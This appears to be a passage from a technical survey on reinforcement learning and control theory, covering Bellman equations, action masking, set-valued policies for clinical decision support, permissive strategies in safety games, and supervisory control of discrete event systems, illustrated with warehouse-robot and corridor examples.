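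Bell and colleagues believe such situations are common when AI systems interact with people or with one another, and they cite reports of human drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars. But drivers learn that a type of car is cautious largely by watching what it does, so its reputation is an ordinary effect of its past actions. A causal agent could take that effect into account if it planned far enough ahead. The dispute matters in practice when others can predict an agent without having watched it act, for instance by reading its source code or running a copy.

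## Policies and sets of acceptable actions in reinforcement learning

If an environment responds only to an agent's actions, and the agent can observe the environment's state, then picking the best action at each step gives the same result as picking the best policy. Most reinforcement learning starts from this case.

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent picks an action a from a non-empty set A(s) of available actions. It then receives a reward with expected value r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability Pr(s′ | s, a). A reward t steps from now is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The agent aims to maximize the expected total of these discounted rewards.

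### The Bellman equation

The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest expected total that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V\*(s) = max [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) ]

with the maximum over a in A(s) and the sum over s′ in S, the set of states. The expression in brackets, usually written Q\*(s, a), is the value of performing a now and acting optimally afterwards.

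Suppose the warehouse robot can be charged, low or stranded, and can always tell which. A delivery now earns 7 points, and γ is 0.8:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charged | go | 7 | charged or low, equally likely | 25 |
| charged | wait or charge | 0 | charged | 20 |
| low | go | 7 | low or stranded, equally likely | 15 |
| low | wait | 0 | low | 16 |
| low | charge | 0 | charged | 20 |
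| stranded | wait | 0 | stranded | 0 |

The optimal values are therefore 25, 20 and 0. Charging is the best action on a low battery even though it gives no immediate reward.

One way to find these values is to guess zero for every state, insert the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the results. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the numbers approach the only solution. After n rounds, they are the optimal values for a robot with n steps left. With a low battery, the robot should make another delivery if it has three or fewer steps left, and charge if it has four or more.

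### When memory and chance are unnecessary

Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. The Bellman equation gives a short proof.

Whatever action the agent picks in state s, its expected reward plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state is at most V\*(s). Picking at random gives an average of such sums, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Remembering the past doesn't help, because the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Over n steps, the same argument shows that the expected discounted reward plus γⁿ times the expected optimal value of the last state is at most V\*(s). As n grows, the last term goes to zero, so no policy can achieve more than V\*(s). A policy that picks an action with the highest Q\* in every state achieves exactly V\*(s).

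If several actions in a state tie for the highest Q\*, the agent can choose any of them each time it visits that state and still act optimally. If a map permits only the actions with the highest Q\* in each state, every policy that complies with it is optimal.

The proof assumes that the task never ends. As the low-battery example shows, a robot whose shift ends at a fixed time needs a clock unless the state includes the time.

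### States that look alike

The proof also fails if the agent cannot tell two states apart. Suppose the charging dock is halfway along an aisle with a bay at each end, and the robot's sensor reports only "bay" in either one. The robot is equally likely to start in either bay and can head east or west. If it heads for the wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the dock earns 10 points and ends the task, and γ is again 0.8.

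| Policy | Expected points |
|---|---|
| always head east, or always head west | 5 |
| toss a coin at every step | 8.3 |
| head east, then west if still in a bay | 9 |
| head for the dock, if the robot can see which bay it is in | 10 |

A memoryless policy has one row for both bays, so it cannot give each its own best action. Tossing a coin at least ensures the robot gets out eventually. A robot with memory does better still, because if it headed east and is still in a bay, it must be in the eastern one.

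*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) has a similar example with three states and a percept that never changes. The best memoryless policy picks one of the two actions with probability about 0.39. The paper credits *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, with the observation that choosing actions at random can help when the percept leaves out relevant information. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives an upper bound on how much randomness the best memoryless policy needs. The bound depends on how many states look alike, not on the rewards.

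It is less clear how often randomness helps in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites several reports that stochastic memoryless policies do better than deterministic ones, but also experiments from 2023 that cast doubt on how generally this holds. It also notes that a deterministic policy with a long enough finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

Finding the best stochastic memoryless policy under partial observation is NP-hard in general, according to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021). Finding an optimal policy takes only polynomial time when the agent observes the full state.

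### The whole history as the state

An agent that remembers everything can treat its history as the state. The process is then a Markov decision process again, because the history contains all the information the agent has received. But no history occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn how good an action is by returning to the same state.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, takes this approach to its extreme with an agent now known as AIXI. Each percept includes a reward. For every possible course of action up to a final step m, AIXI considers all the percepts that might follow. It then picks

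aₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ

where each maximum is over an action, each sum is over the percept that follows it, and ξ is the probability of those percepts given the history and the actions.

AIXI is not given the true environment, so ξ is a mixture of all programs that could be producing the percepts, excluding those that contradict the history. A program of length l bits has weight 2⁻ˡ, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight.

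Hutter proves that these predictions converge to the true probabilities if the environment is computable, but only along the actual history. Predictions about actions the agent never tries may remain wrong, so the result does not guarantee that AIXI's actions become optimal. Hutter expected that they would, by analogy with results on pure prediction.

AIXI is also uncomputable. A version limited to programs of l bits that run for time t takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. For 100-bit programs, that is about 10³⁰ · t steps.

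### Removing actions

If a rule reduces A(s), the set of actions available in state s, to a permitted subset K(s), the only change to the Bellman equation is that the maximum is taken over K(s). This can never raise the optimal value, because every policy that complies with K was already available without the rule.

For the robot that can observe its charge, forbidding "go" on a low battery does not lower the optimal value, since charging is better anyway. Forbidding "charge" on a low battery lowers the optimal value from 20 to 11.7 in the low state. It also lowers the value from 25 to 19.4 in the charged state, even though the rule doesn't forbid any action there.

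The argument assumes that the rule changes nothing else. If a blackmailer leaves the agent alone because the agent cannot pay, losing the option to pay is an advantage.

Removing actions can also help an agent learn, because it has fewer actions to try. Designers of game-playing agents do this when many actions are invalid in most states. They apply a mask that removes invalid actions, such as buying an item without enough gold, before the agent chooses.

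*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how a mask rules out invalid actions. A neural network gives every action a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. With four equal scores, each action has a probability of 0.25. If one of the four actions is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, so its probability is practically zero and the other three have a probability of one third each. When the agent learns from the outcome, the invalid action's score doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón prove that the learning rule is still correct for the masked policy.

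They compared masks with penalties in a simplified strategy game, in which the agent had to harvest resources and counted as successful at 40 points. On larger maps, more of the possible choices are invalid. An agent that selects a location at random finds one of its own units 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% of the time on the largest. The mask ruled out invalid units and targets but not every other kind of invalid action. The penalties were 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point per invalid action. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and these are its average points over the last ten games, averaged over four runs:

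| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Trained with the mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents earned their first point within about 400 steps on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, the penalised agents took about 8,000 to 17,000 steps to do so. Agents trained on that map with a penalty of 0.1 or 1 learned to avoid selecting invalid units but averaged zero points over their last ten games.

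A more recent paper, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller advantage from masking. It compared agents trained with and without masks in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The strongest type of agent scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one. In a simpler version of the game, the same type scored slightly higher without a mask (19.2) than with one (18.9).

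Zabounidis and colleagues also explain why agents without masks learn slowly. The action "descend" works only on a staircase. Before an agent finds one, it learns that descending is useless, and because its network uses the same parameters for all states, it also becomes less likely to descend on a staircase. In Craftax, the probability of descending on a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within the first 50 million frames and took more than 100 million frames to get back above 1%.

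However, the agent that scored 45.6 with its mask scored −0.9 without it. The mask had kept it from taking invalid actions, so it had never learned to recognise them. Zabounidis and colleagues solved most of this problem by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. The agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions in place of the mask.

The same can happen when a mask enforces a rule. The agent complies while the mask is in place, but its learned policy may not comply without it.

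### Leaving the choice to a person

A designer can also use a set of actions to let a person make the final choice. Milani Fard and Pineau's recommendation system, described earlier, gives each state s a non-empty set K(s) ⊆ A(s), from which a doctor or other user picks. Milani Fard and Pineau call K a non-deterministic policy. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, prefer "set-valued policy", because K always gives the same set for the same state.

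A set-valued policy does not say how likely the user is to pick each action, so it has no expected value in the ordinary sense. Milani Fard and Pineau use its worst-case value, which is what the user can expect after always making the worst choice from the sets:

W(s) = min [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · W(s′) ]

with the minimum over a in K(s). The only differences from the Bellman equation are the minimum and the smaller set of actions.

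If K allows the robot to go or charge when its battery is low, but only to go when it is charged, the worst choice on a low battery is to go. The worst-case values are then 11.7 when the battery is low and 19.4 when it is charged. If K also allows waiting in both states, both values fall to 0, because the robot may wait forever.

To calculate W, one can remove every action outside K, reverse the sign of every reward, and solve the resulting Markov decision process by standard methods. Its optimal value in state s is −W(s), because minimizing a quantity is the same as maximizing its negative.

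This is an ordinary decision process, so one of its optimal policies is deterministic and memoryless. That policy makes the worst choices for the original problem. Song and Marrero point out that choosing at random or according to the history can't lead to a worse result. The guarantee therefore also covers a doctor who treats two patients in the same state differently.

Milani Fard and Pineau accept a set-valued policy if W(s) is at least (1 − ε) · V\*(s) in every state s, where ε is the largest share of the optimal value that the user may lose. Adding an action to a set never raises W, so if a set-valued policy fails this condition, every set-valued policy that contains it fails too.

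### How small losses add up

Suppose the robot chooses a route and then a shelf on each trip. The best route earns 2 points and the best shelf earns 8, and each has an alternative that earns 0.6 points less. The robot's total for each trip may be at most 1 point below the best possible total, and rewards are not discounted.

| Routes allowed | Shelves allowed | Worst loss | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
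| best only | best only | 0 | yes |
| both | best only | 0.6 | yes |
| best only | both | 0.6 | yes |
| both | both | 1.2 | no |

A map can include either alternative and remain acceptable, but not both. Nothing can be added to either of the two maps with one alternative without making it unacceptable, and neither map contains the other, so there is no single largest acceptable map. The designer has to decide whether the robot gets a choice of routes or a choice of shelves. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example with a 5% limit, in which combining two acceptable set-valued policies produces an unacceptable one.

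A map that depends on the history solves the problem here. It can allow both shelves after the best route but only the best shelf after the alternative route, so it rules out only the combination that loses 1.2 points.

But if the limit applies to the average loss, memory may not be enough. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two shelves, each with an alternative way of unloading that loses 1.2 points. Allowing the alternative at one shelf gives an average loss of at most 0.6 points, and allowing it at both gives at most 1.2. If the limit is an average of 1 point per trip, the designer can allow the alternative at only one shelf and again has to choose which, even though the robot remembers everything. Requirements that only forbid reaching certain states do not add up in this way, and a largest map often exists for them, as the next section explains.

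### Two ways to find large sets

Milani Fard and Pineau look for the acceptable set-valued policy with the most actions in total. Their first method is a mixed integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has a variable that is 1 if the set includes the action and 0 if not. Every state must have at least one included action, and no state's worst-case value W(s) may fall below the limit. For each included action, the program also requires W(s) to be no larger than the value that action leads to. For excluded actions, it adds a constant large enough that this requirement has no effect. A standard solver then maximises the number of included actions, though in the worst case its running time is exponential in the number of state-action pairs.

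The second method is a search that starts from a small set-valued policy and adds one action at a time. After each addition, it calculates W again. If W is too low anywhere, it abandons that branch, since further additions cannot help. The starting point is what Milani Fard and Pineau call the conservative policy, which includes an action if

r(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · (1 − ε) · V\*(s′) ≥ (1 − ε) · V\*(s)

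This test assumes that later choices will use up the whole permitted loss. It checks each action separately, so there is exactly one largest policy that passes.

Milani Fard and Pineau state that the conservative policy is contained in every acceptable policy to which no action can be added without making it unacceptable. The robot's two decisions are a counterexample. With ε = 10%, the limit is 9 points for the whole trip and 7.2 for the shelf alone. The alternative shelf passes the conservative test because it earns 7.4, but the alternative route fails because 1.4 + 7.2 is only 8.6. A search that starts from the conservative policy therefore never finds the acceptable policy with both routes and one shelf. If there were three alternative routes instead of one, the policy with all the routes and one shelf would have five actions and the conservative policy only three, so the search would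 miss the largest acceptable policy. The search can start from other policies, but it would have to try several to be complete.

In a test on data from a trial with more than 4,000 depression patients, the model had 16 states, one for each of four levels of severity at each of four treatment steps, and 19 treatments. The resulting 304 state-treatment pairs were too many for the mixed integer program. The search took 1.4 seconds with ε = 0 and about two minutes with ε = 2%. For each level of severity at the second treatment step, the search returned one treatment with ε = 0 and two to four with ε = 2%.

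Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that finding the largest acceptable policy is NP-complete but could not prove it. Song and Marrero have since proved that the problem is NP-hard if some actions count more than others. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each optional action is an item, its loss is the item's weight, and the loss limit is the weight limit. The difficulty of the original problem, in which every action counts the same, is still an open question.

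### An experiment with human users

To test whether such recommendations help people, Milani Fard and Pineau designed a game based on a version of Wikipedia for schools. Players had ten clicks to visit as many pages containing a target word as possible. They could click any word. The game then searched for that word together with a keyword from the current page and opened one of the top eight results at random.

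The model of the game had 20 states, one for each topic that an algorithm had identified in the pages. Each of its 20 actions was a group of 20 keywords. Milani Fard and Pineau estimated the probabilities and rewards from 200,000 random clicks, and set up the model so that its best policy would play about as well as a person.

Volunteers recruited online played either without help or with highlighted words from a set-valued policy with ε = 10%. The computer also played alone, using its best policy. These are the average numbers of pages found:

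| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints | p-value for the effect of hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

Each average for people comes from 67 to 123 players, and the computer's averages come from 1,000 games. For the first three words, people with hints did better than either people or the computer alone. For "animal", the computer played worse than people, and its hints made little difference.

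The evidence is suggestive but limited. The experiment used seven target words, but three had too few players to analyse. A common correction for testing four words would require a p-value below 0.0125, and only "marriage" meets that threshold. More importantly, nobody played with hints from the computer's single best action, so the hints may have helped because they came from a good model rather than because they left players a choice.

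### Learning the sets from experience

Both of Milani Fard and Pineau's methods need a model of the environment. Tang and colleagues developed one that learns from experience instead.

Learning Q\* and including every action with Q\*(s, a) of at least (1 − ε) · V\*(s) can let losses add up to more than the fraction ε, because Q\*(s, a) is the value of an action when all later choices are optimal. On the robot's trip, the alternative route has a Q\* of 9.4, above the limit of 9, and the alternative shelf has 7.4, above its limit of 7.2. Both are therefore included, but a robot that chooses both earns only 8.8, which is below the limit of 9 for the whole trip.

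Tang and colleagues therefore compare the limit with the worst-case value of each action, given the sets that the method will allow later. For the robot, we can calculate these values backwards, starting with the shelf. The alternative shelf has a value of 7.4 and passes. The alternative route then has a worst-case value of 1.4 + 7.4 = 8.8 and fails. When the method can allow only one of two alternatives, it keeps the later one, even if the user would have preferred a choice at the earlier step.

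The learning algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's worst-case value. After an action takes the agent from s to s′, the algorithm lists the actions at s′ whose current estimates pass the test. It then moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus γ times the lowest estimate on the list. If the list is empty, it uses the highest estimate at s′ instead. The algorithm also needs V\*, which an ordinary learning method can estimate beforehand or at the same time.

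If no state can recur and no reward is negative, exactly one set-valued policy satisfies the rule, and Tang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to it. Other problems may have no such policy, but the team also tested the method on some of these, including the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sepsis model had 750 patient states and 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They report that the algorithm converged well in practice and found treatments that were medically plausible alternatives to one another.

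They also defend setting the limit as a percentage, because a fixed loss that hardly matters to a fairly healthy patient could be devastating to a very sick one, whose chances are lower to begin with.

### When the model is uncertain

A worst-case value is only as reliable as the model behind it, and medical models rely on estimates. Song and Marrero therefore consider a whole set of plausible models. The same sets of recommended actions must work for all of them, however the user chooses. For each model M, the loss is the difference between the optimal value and the worst-case value in that model, and the largest loss in state s is

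L(s) = max [ V\*(s) − W(s) ], over all plausible models M

The set-valued policy is acceptable if L(s) is within the limit in every state. Comparing each model with its own optimum matters because no treatment can achieve much if a patient's outlook is poor. A fixed target would be impossible to reach in such a model, or too easy in one where the outlook is better.

Even checking a given set-valued policy is hard. Song and Marrero prove that if each reward and probability can vary independently within a range, finding a model in which the policy loses too much is NP-hard, even when the policy recommends just one action in each state. Checking only the extreme values of the probabilities can miss the largest loss. In an example with three states, the loss is at most about 1.43 at the extremes but reaches about 1.63 in between.

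Their algorithms therefore calculate an upper bound on the loss and add an action only if the bound stays within the limit. They may reject an acceptable action but never accept one that breaks the guarantee. A simple bound subtracts the lowest worst-case value in any model from the highest optimal value in any model. This can greatly exaggerate the loss because the two values may come from different models. In one example where several actions share an uncertain reward, comparing actions within the same model reduced the bound from about 0.21 to the true loss of 0.01.

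Song and Marrero applied the method to treating high blood pressure. They built models for 4,590 participants in a US health survey, aged 40 to 60, who represent 66.5 million adults. Each model covers ten yearly choices among up to 196 drug combinations, including no treatment. Future blood pressure and two cholesterol measures are uncertain. For 34.5 million of these adults, medical restrictions ruled out every option except no treatment, and the study concerns the other 32.0 million.

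The limit was a loss of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health. Within this limit, the algorithm could guarantee 93.6% of the 32.0 million a choice of treatments in at least one year and state of health. Another 0.7% had an acceptable plan but no choice of treatments. For 3.4%, no plan could meet the limit under every forecast, and the remaining 2.2% were undecided.

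Song and Marrero then built plans in the same way using only the central forecast. Only 0.2% of these adults had a plan that stayed within the limit under all the other forecasts. Among the rejected plans, the median of the largest losses they found was 0.30 quality-adjusted life-years, ten times the limit. A set of treatments that seem equally good under one forecast can include some that are much worse under another.

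The 93.6% figure depends on the range of forecasts and on the assumption that patients respond to each drug as expected. Song and Marrero varied only the forecasts in the main study, and no doctors or patients took part.

In the models, patients lose little by having a choice. Under the central forecast, always making the worst choice from the recommended sets loses patients an average of 0.0067 quality-adjusted life-years, or about two and a half days, compared with the best possible treatment. A patient who always picks the option with the fewest drugs loses about one day on average compared with the best choices from the same sets, and changes treatment less often.

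## The largest set of permitted actions that keeps a system safe

If the requirement is never to enter certain states, and the agent can observe the state and can stay safe at all, then one map is the most permissive. It guarantees safety and allows everything that any other safe map allows, and a short algorithm finds it. A limit on losses can instead leave the designer with several acceptable maps, none of which allows everything the others allow.

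### A corridor with a pit

For example, a robot is in a corridor with positions 0 to 4 and a pit at 4. At each step it can move one position left, stay, or move one position right, except that it cannot move left from 0. Movement is reliable at 0, 1 and 2. At 3 the floor is slippery, and any action may end in the pit.

The only rule is never to enter the pit, and moving from 2 to 3 doesn't break it. But at 3 no action is sure to keep the robot out of the pit, so a safe map can't permit the move from 2 to 3.

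Problems of this kind are called safety games. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a game between a controller, which picks an action a in state s, and an environment, which picks the next state from a non-empty set T(s, a). In the corridor, T(2, right) = {3} and T(3, left) = {2, 4}. The controller loses if the game ever enters a bad state. The model has no probabilities, so a slip that happens once in a million steps counts as much as one that happens every time. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the bad states forever, whatever the environment picks.

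To find the winning region, let W be the set of all states that are not bad, and then:

1. Remove from W every state in which each available action has a possible next state outside W.
2. Repeat step 1 until it removes nothing.

The permitted actions in each remaining state s are those that are sure to stay in W:

K(s) = { a ∈ A(s) : T(s, a) ⊆ W }

In the corridor, W starts as {0, 1, 2, 3}. The first pass removes 3, because every action there may lead to 4. Now "right" at 2 leads outside W, but "left" and "stay" do not, so 2 remains. The second pass removes nothing, and the winning region is {0, 1, 2}.

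| State | Available actions | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay, right | stay, right |
| 1 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| 2 | left, stay, right | left, stay |

There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 memoryless policies over these three states, and 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 of them comply with K. The other six all go right at 2. For a robot that starts at 0, only one of the six is dangerous, the one that also goes right at 0 and 1. The other five never reach 2. Excluding them doesn't limit how this robot can behave, because changing their action at 2 to "stay" gives a compliant policy with the same behaviour.

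The algorithm never removes a state from which the robot could have stayed safe. It removes a state only when every action there may lead to a bad state or to one already removed, so the environment can force the robot into a bad state step by step. From the states that remain, every permitted action leads back into W. An action outside K(s) may lead out of W, where the environment can force a bad state, so no safe policy can use it. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies* (2002), prove that this holds even for policies with memory, so the most permissive map needs only the current state.

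The same algorithm can keep a robot away from situations in which its rules conflict. It starts with the actions that the rules permit, rather than all available actions, and first removes any state where the rules permit none. The safety officer's and fire officer's rules together left the warehouse robot without a permitted action whenever a person was ahead in an aisle. The robot cannot stop workers from walking into an aisle, so the algorithm would forbid it to enter any aisle that workers can reach. If they can reach every aisle, the robot has to stay at the dock.

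### Why safe maps can be combined

A largest map exists because the union of two safe maps is safe. Call a map K safe on a set of states W if W contains no bad states and, in every state of W, K permits at least one action and every action it permits is sure to lead back into W. Suppose K₁ is safe on W₁ and K₂ is safe on W₂. Their union is defined on W₁ ∪ W₂ and permits an action in a state if the state is in W₁ and K₁ permits the action there, or if the state is in W₂ and K₂ permits it there.

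Every action the combined map permits comes from K₁ or K₂, so it leads into W₁ or W₂. The union of W₁ and W₂ contains no bad states, and the robot can switch between the two maps any number of times without leaving it. Combining all safe maps in this way gives a safe map that contains every other safe map.

The proof uses each map's entries only in states where that map is safe. Suppose one map says "stay" at 0 and "right" at 2, and another says "right" at 0 and 1 and "stay" at 2. Each keeps a robot that starts at 0 out of the pit. If we merge the tables row by row, the robot may go right three times and reach the pit at 3. This can happen because the merged table includes the first map's entry for 2. That map is not safe at 2, but a robot following it from 0 never gets there.

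A robot inside the winning region can take any sequence of permitted actions and still be able to stay safe. Near-optimal actions cannot be combined this freely, because their small losses add up and can exceed the loss limit.

### A requirement without a largest map

Now suppose the robot must also eventually reach 0. It may wait at 1 for any finite number of steps, as long as it then goes left.

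For every number n, let Kₙ permit any safe action during the first n steps and only "left" after that, until the robot reaches 0. Each of these maps guarantees that the robot arrives within n + 2 steps, and each permits more than the one before. A map that permitted everything they permit would permit "stay" at every step, so the robot could wait forever. There is therefore no largest map that guarantees arrival.

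Bernet and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose a run stays in the winning region but violates the requirement, as when the robot waits at 1 forever. After any finite part of the run, the robot can still succeed, so some winning strategy allows that part. A largest strategy would have to allow every finite part, and therefore the whole losing run. So a largest strategy can exist only if staying in the winning region is enough to win, which makes the problem essentially a safety game.

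If the requirement has a deadline, a largest map exists again. "Reach 0 within ten steps" is a safety requirement if the state includes a clock, because any state past the deadline without having reached 0 is a bad state. But someone has to choose the deadline, and a longer one always allows more actions.

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, measured what a longer deadline is worth. In their test, two robots take turns to move on a 3 × 3 grid. The controlled robot must never collide with the other and must keep returning to one of two corner cells. It earns one point whenever the robots are diagonal to each other, but it has to discover this by learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can earn at most 10. Wen and colleagues limited the number of moves between visits to the corners, computed the largest map for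 each limit, and let the robot learn within it:

| Counter limit | Highest value learned | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 seconds |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 seconds |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 seconds |

A memoryless map that guaranteed the visits without a counter gave only 5.74. Raising the limit from 14 to 20 more than tripled the learning time but added only 0.16 points.

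Without a limit, there may be no best policy. Wen and colleagues describe a game in which an agent earns 10 points for every step it waits but must eventually move on. Any policy that moves on earns less than one that waits one step longer.

### Permissive strategies and templates

When there is no largest map, Bernet and colleagues settle for a permissive strategy, which allows every behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy. They want it to allow many behaviours because a controller with several options can keep working when a temporary fault blocks one of them, and because a designer may want to add requirements later.

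The method applies to parity games, which can express a wide range of requirements on endless runs. Each state has a number, and the controller wins if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. In the corridor, state 0 gets the number 0, and states 1 and 2 get the number 1. The robot stays at state 0 once it gets there.

A memoryless policy that visits position 1 or position 2 twice before reaching 0 is in a loop and will never reach 0, so a successful one spends at most two steps at these positions. Bernet and colleagues would add a counter for these steps to the state, treat states with a count above two as bad, and solve the resulting safety game. The robot must then go left twice if it starts at 2, but may wait once if it starts at 1. No successful memoryless policy waits, so the result allows slightly more than the definition requires. A higher limit would allow even more.

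In general, the method needs a counter for every odd number, which can make the game exponentially larger. Bernet and colleagues avoid building the whole expanded game. With n states and d different numbers, their algorithm runs in time of order n^(d/2 + 1), which then matched the best known bound for finding only the winning region.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid choosing a limit by placing conditions on the whole run. Their strategy templates contain three types of condition:

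- The agent must never make an unsafe move.
- The agent may make a co-live move only finitely many times.
- If the agent is infinitely often in a state where a move from a live group begins, it must make some move from that group infinitely often.

In the corridor, "right" at 2 is unsafe. The actions "left" at 1 and "left" at 2 can each form a live group. The robot may wait at 1 for any finite time, but not forever. No finite log can show that a robot has broken a live-group condition, so a filter that checks one action at a time cannot enforce it.

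Building a policy from a conflict-free template is easy. The agent drops all unsafe and co-live moves and, in each state, cycles through the rest. If a motor fails and one move becomes unavailable, the agent can often switch to another move that the template allows, without solving the game again.

A template can still exclude successful strategies. In an example from Anand and colleagues, the agent has to keep visiting a goal. It can go there directly or take a detour, from which the environment sends it either to the goal or back. An agent that tries the detour first, and goes directly only after being sent back, always succeeds. But the template excludes this strategy because it requires the agent to make the direct move infinitely often, and the agent never makes that move if the environment always sends it from the detour to the goal.

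Templates for different requirements can also conflict, such as when one requires a move infinitely often and another allows it only finitely often. The method then adds a requirement that the agent eventually stop visiting the states where the conflict occurs, and recomputes. This can miss solutions, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 test problems.

*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to games in which both sides move at once. In its example, a robot has to enter a green cell alone while another robot moves around the same small grid. The other robot can always stop it if its direction is predictable, but it succeeds with probability 1 if it gives both directions a positive probability whenever it tries. A template for such a game has to specify which actions must have positive probability, whereas a permitted-action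 map specifies only which actions may have it.

### Supervisory control

Control theory has its own version of the largest safe map. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), survey a theory they had founded for systems that produce a sequence of events, such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown". A supervisor observes the events so far and determines which may come next. Formally, it is a function

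f: L → Γ

where L is the set of event strings that the system can produce and Γ contains the sets of events that the supervisor can enable. Breakdowns and other uncontrollable events belong to every set in Γ, because no supervisor can disable them.

A supervisor resembles a permitted-action map on histories, but it does not pick the next event. The system may produce any enabled event that is possible at that point. Uncontrollable events correspond to the environment's moves in a safety game.

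Ramadge and Wonham call a set of event strings controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow the beginning of a string in the set, the extended string is also the beginning of a string in the set. The union of controllable sets is controllable, so every requirement contains a largest controllable part. The supervisor that produces this part restricts the system as little as possible. If the system has m states and the requirement has n, computing this part takes at most m × n passes, but m can grow exponentially with the number of machines in a factory.

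Their best-known example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The best supervisor lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in, and the cat can roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only the rooms it can get back from.

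The requirement that the animals can always return has a largest solution, but a requirement that they eventually do return would not. If two supervisors each keep a return possible, any string that one of them allows can still end in a return under that supervisor, and so also under their union. The animals can wait forever without violating the first requirement, as long as they can still return.

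If requirements only forbid sequences of events, a designer can also compute the best supervisor for each requirement and enable only the events that all these supervisors enable. The result is the best supervisor for all the requirements together. This works because a supervisor may disable every event it controls and let the system stop. But two supervisors that each keep a task possible can make it impossible when combined, so the designer has to check for this separately.

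### Events that the supervisor cannot see

If the supervisor misses some events, it has to enable the same events after any two histories that look alike to it. There may then be several best supervisors, none of which allows everything the others do.

Suppose two robots, A and B, are waiting on opposite sides of a bay with room for one. A sensor registers robots leaving the bay but not entering it. The supervisor can safely let either A or B enter, but if it enables both, A may enter undetected while B still has permission. With a sensor at the entrance, the supervisor could enable both and withdraw B's permission as soon as A entered.

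The intersection rule for indistinguishable states gives a single answer here, which is to let neither robot in, because the other might already be inside. The supervisor can permit more if it takes its own past decisions into account. If it has never let B enter, the bay is free for A. It could instead reserve the bay for B, but a supervisor that allowed everything permitted under either policy could let both robots in at once.

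*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) explains why the union fails. The standard test for whether a supervisor has enough information compares histories that look the same to the supervisor, but only those it allows. A supervisor that lets only A enter passes, because it allows no history in which B has entered. The union fails because it contains both histories in which A has entered and histories in which B has.

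One remedy is a stricter condition called normality. Ramadge and Wonham use it because the union of normal sets is normal, so a largest solution exists again. But under this condition, a supervisor can disable only events it can see. In the bay example, it could not keep either robot out, so no supervisor passes.

Ramadge and Wonham's example shows a milder loss of permitted actions. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section at once. The supervisor cannot detect a vehicle passing from the first section to the second, but it could hold the vehicle back with a stoplight there. The supervisor based on normality never uses this light, and keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section. A supervisor that used the light could let the second vehicle into the first section earlier and hold it there.

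Cai and colleagues propose relative observability, a condition stronger than observability but weaker than normality. It compares histories that look the same to the supervisor, using one reference set for all candidate supervisors. The union of two sets that meet the condition therefore meets it too, and a supervisor may disable events it cannot see. On the track, this allows strictly more than normality does. In the bay, it still lets neither robot in if the reference set includes every history without a collision. There is always a single largest solution, but it may exclude actions that a particular supervisor could have safely allowed.

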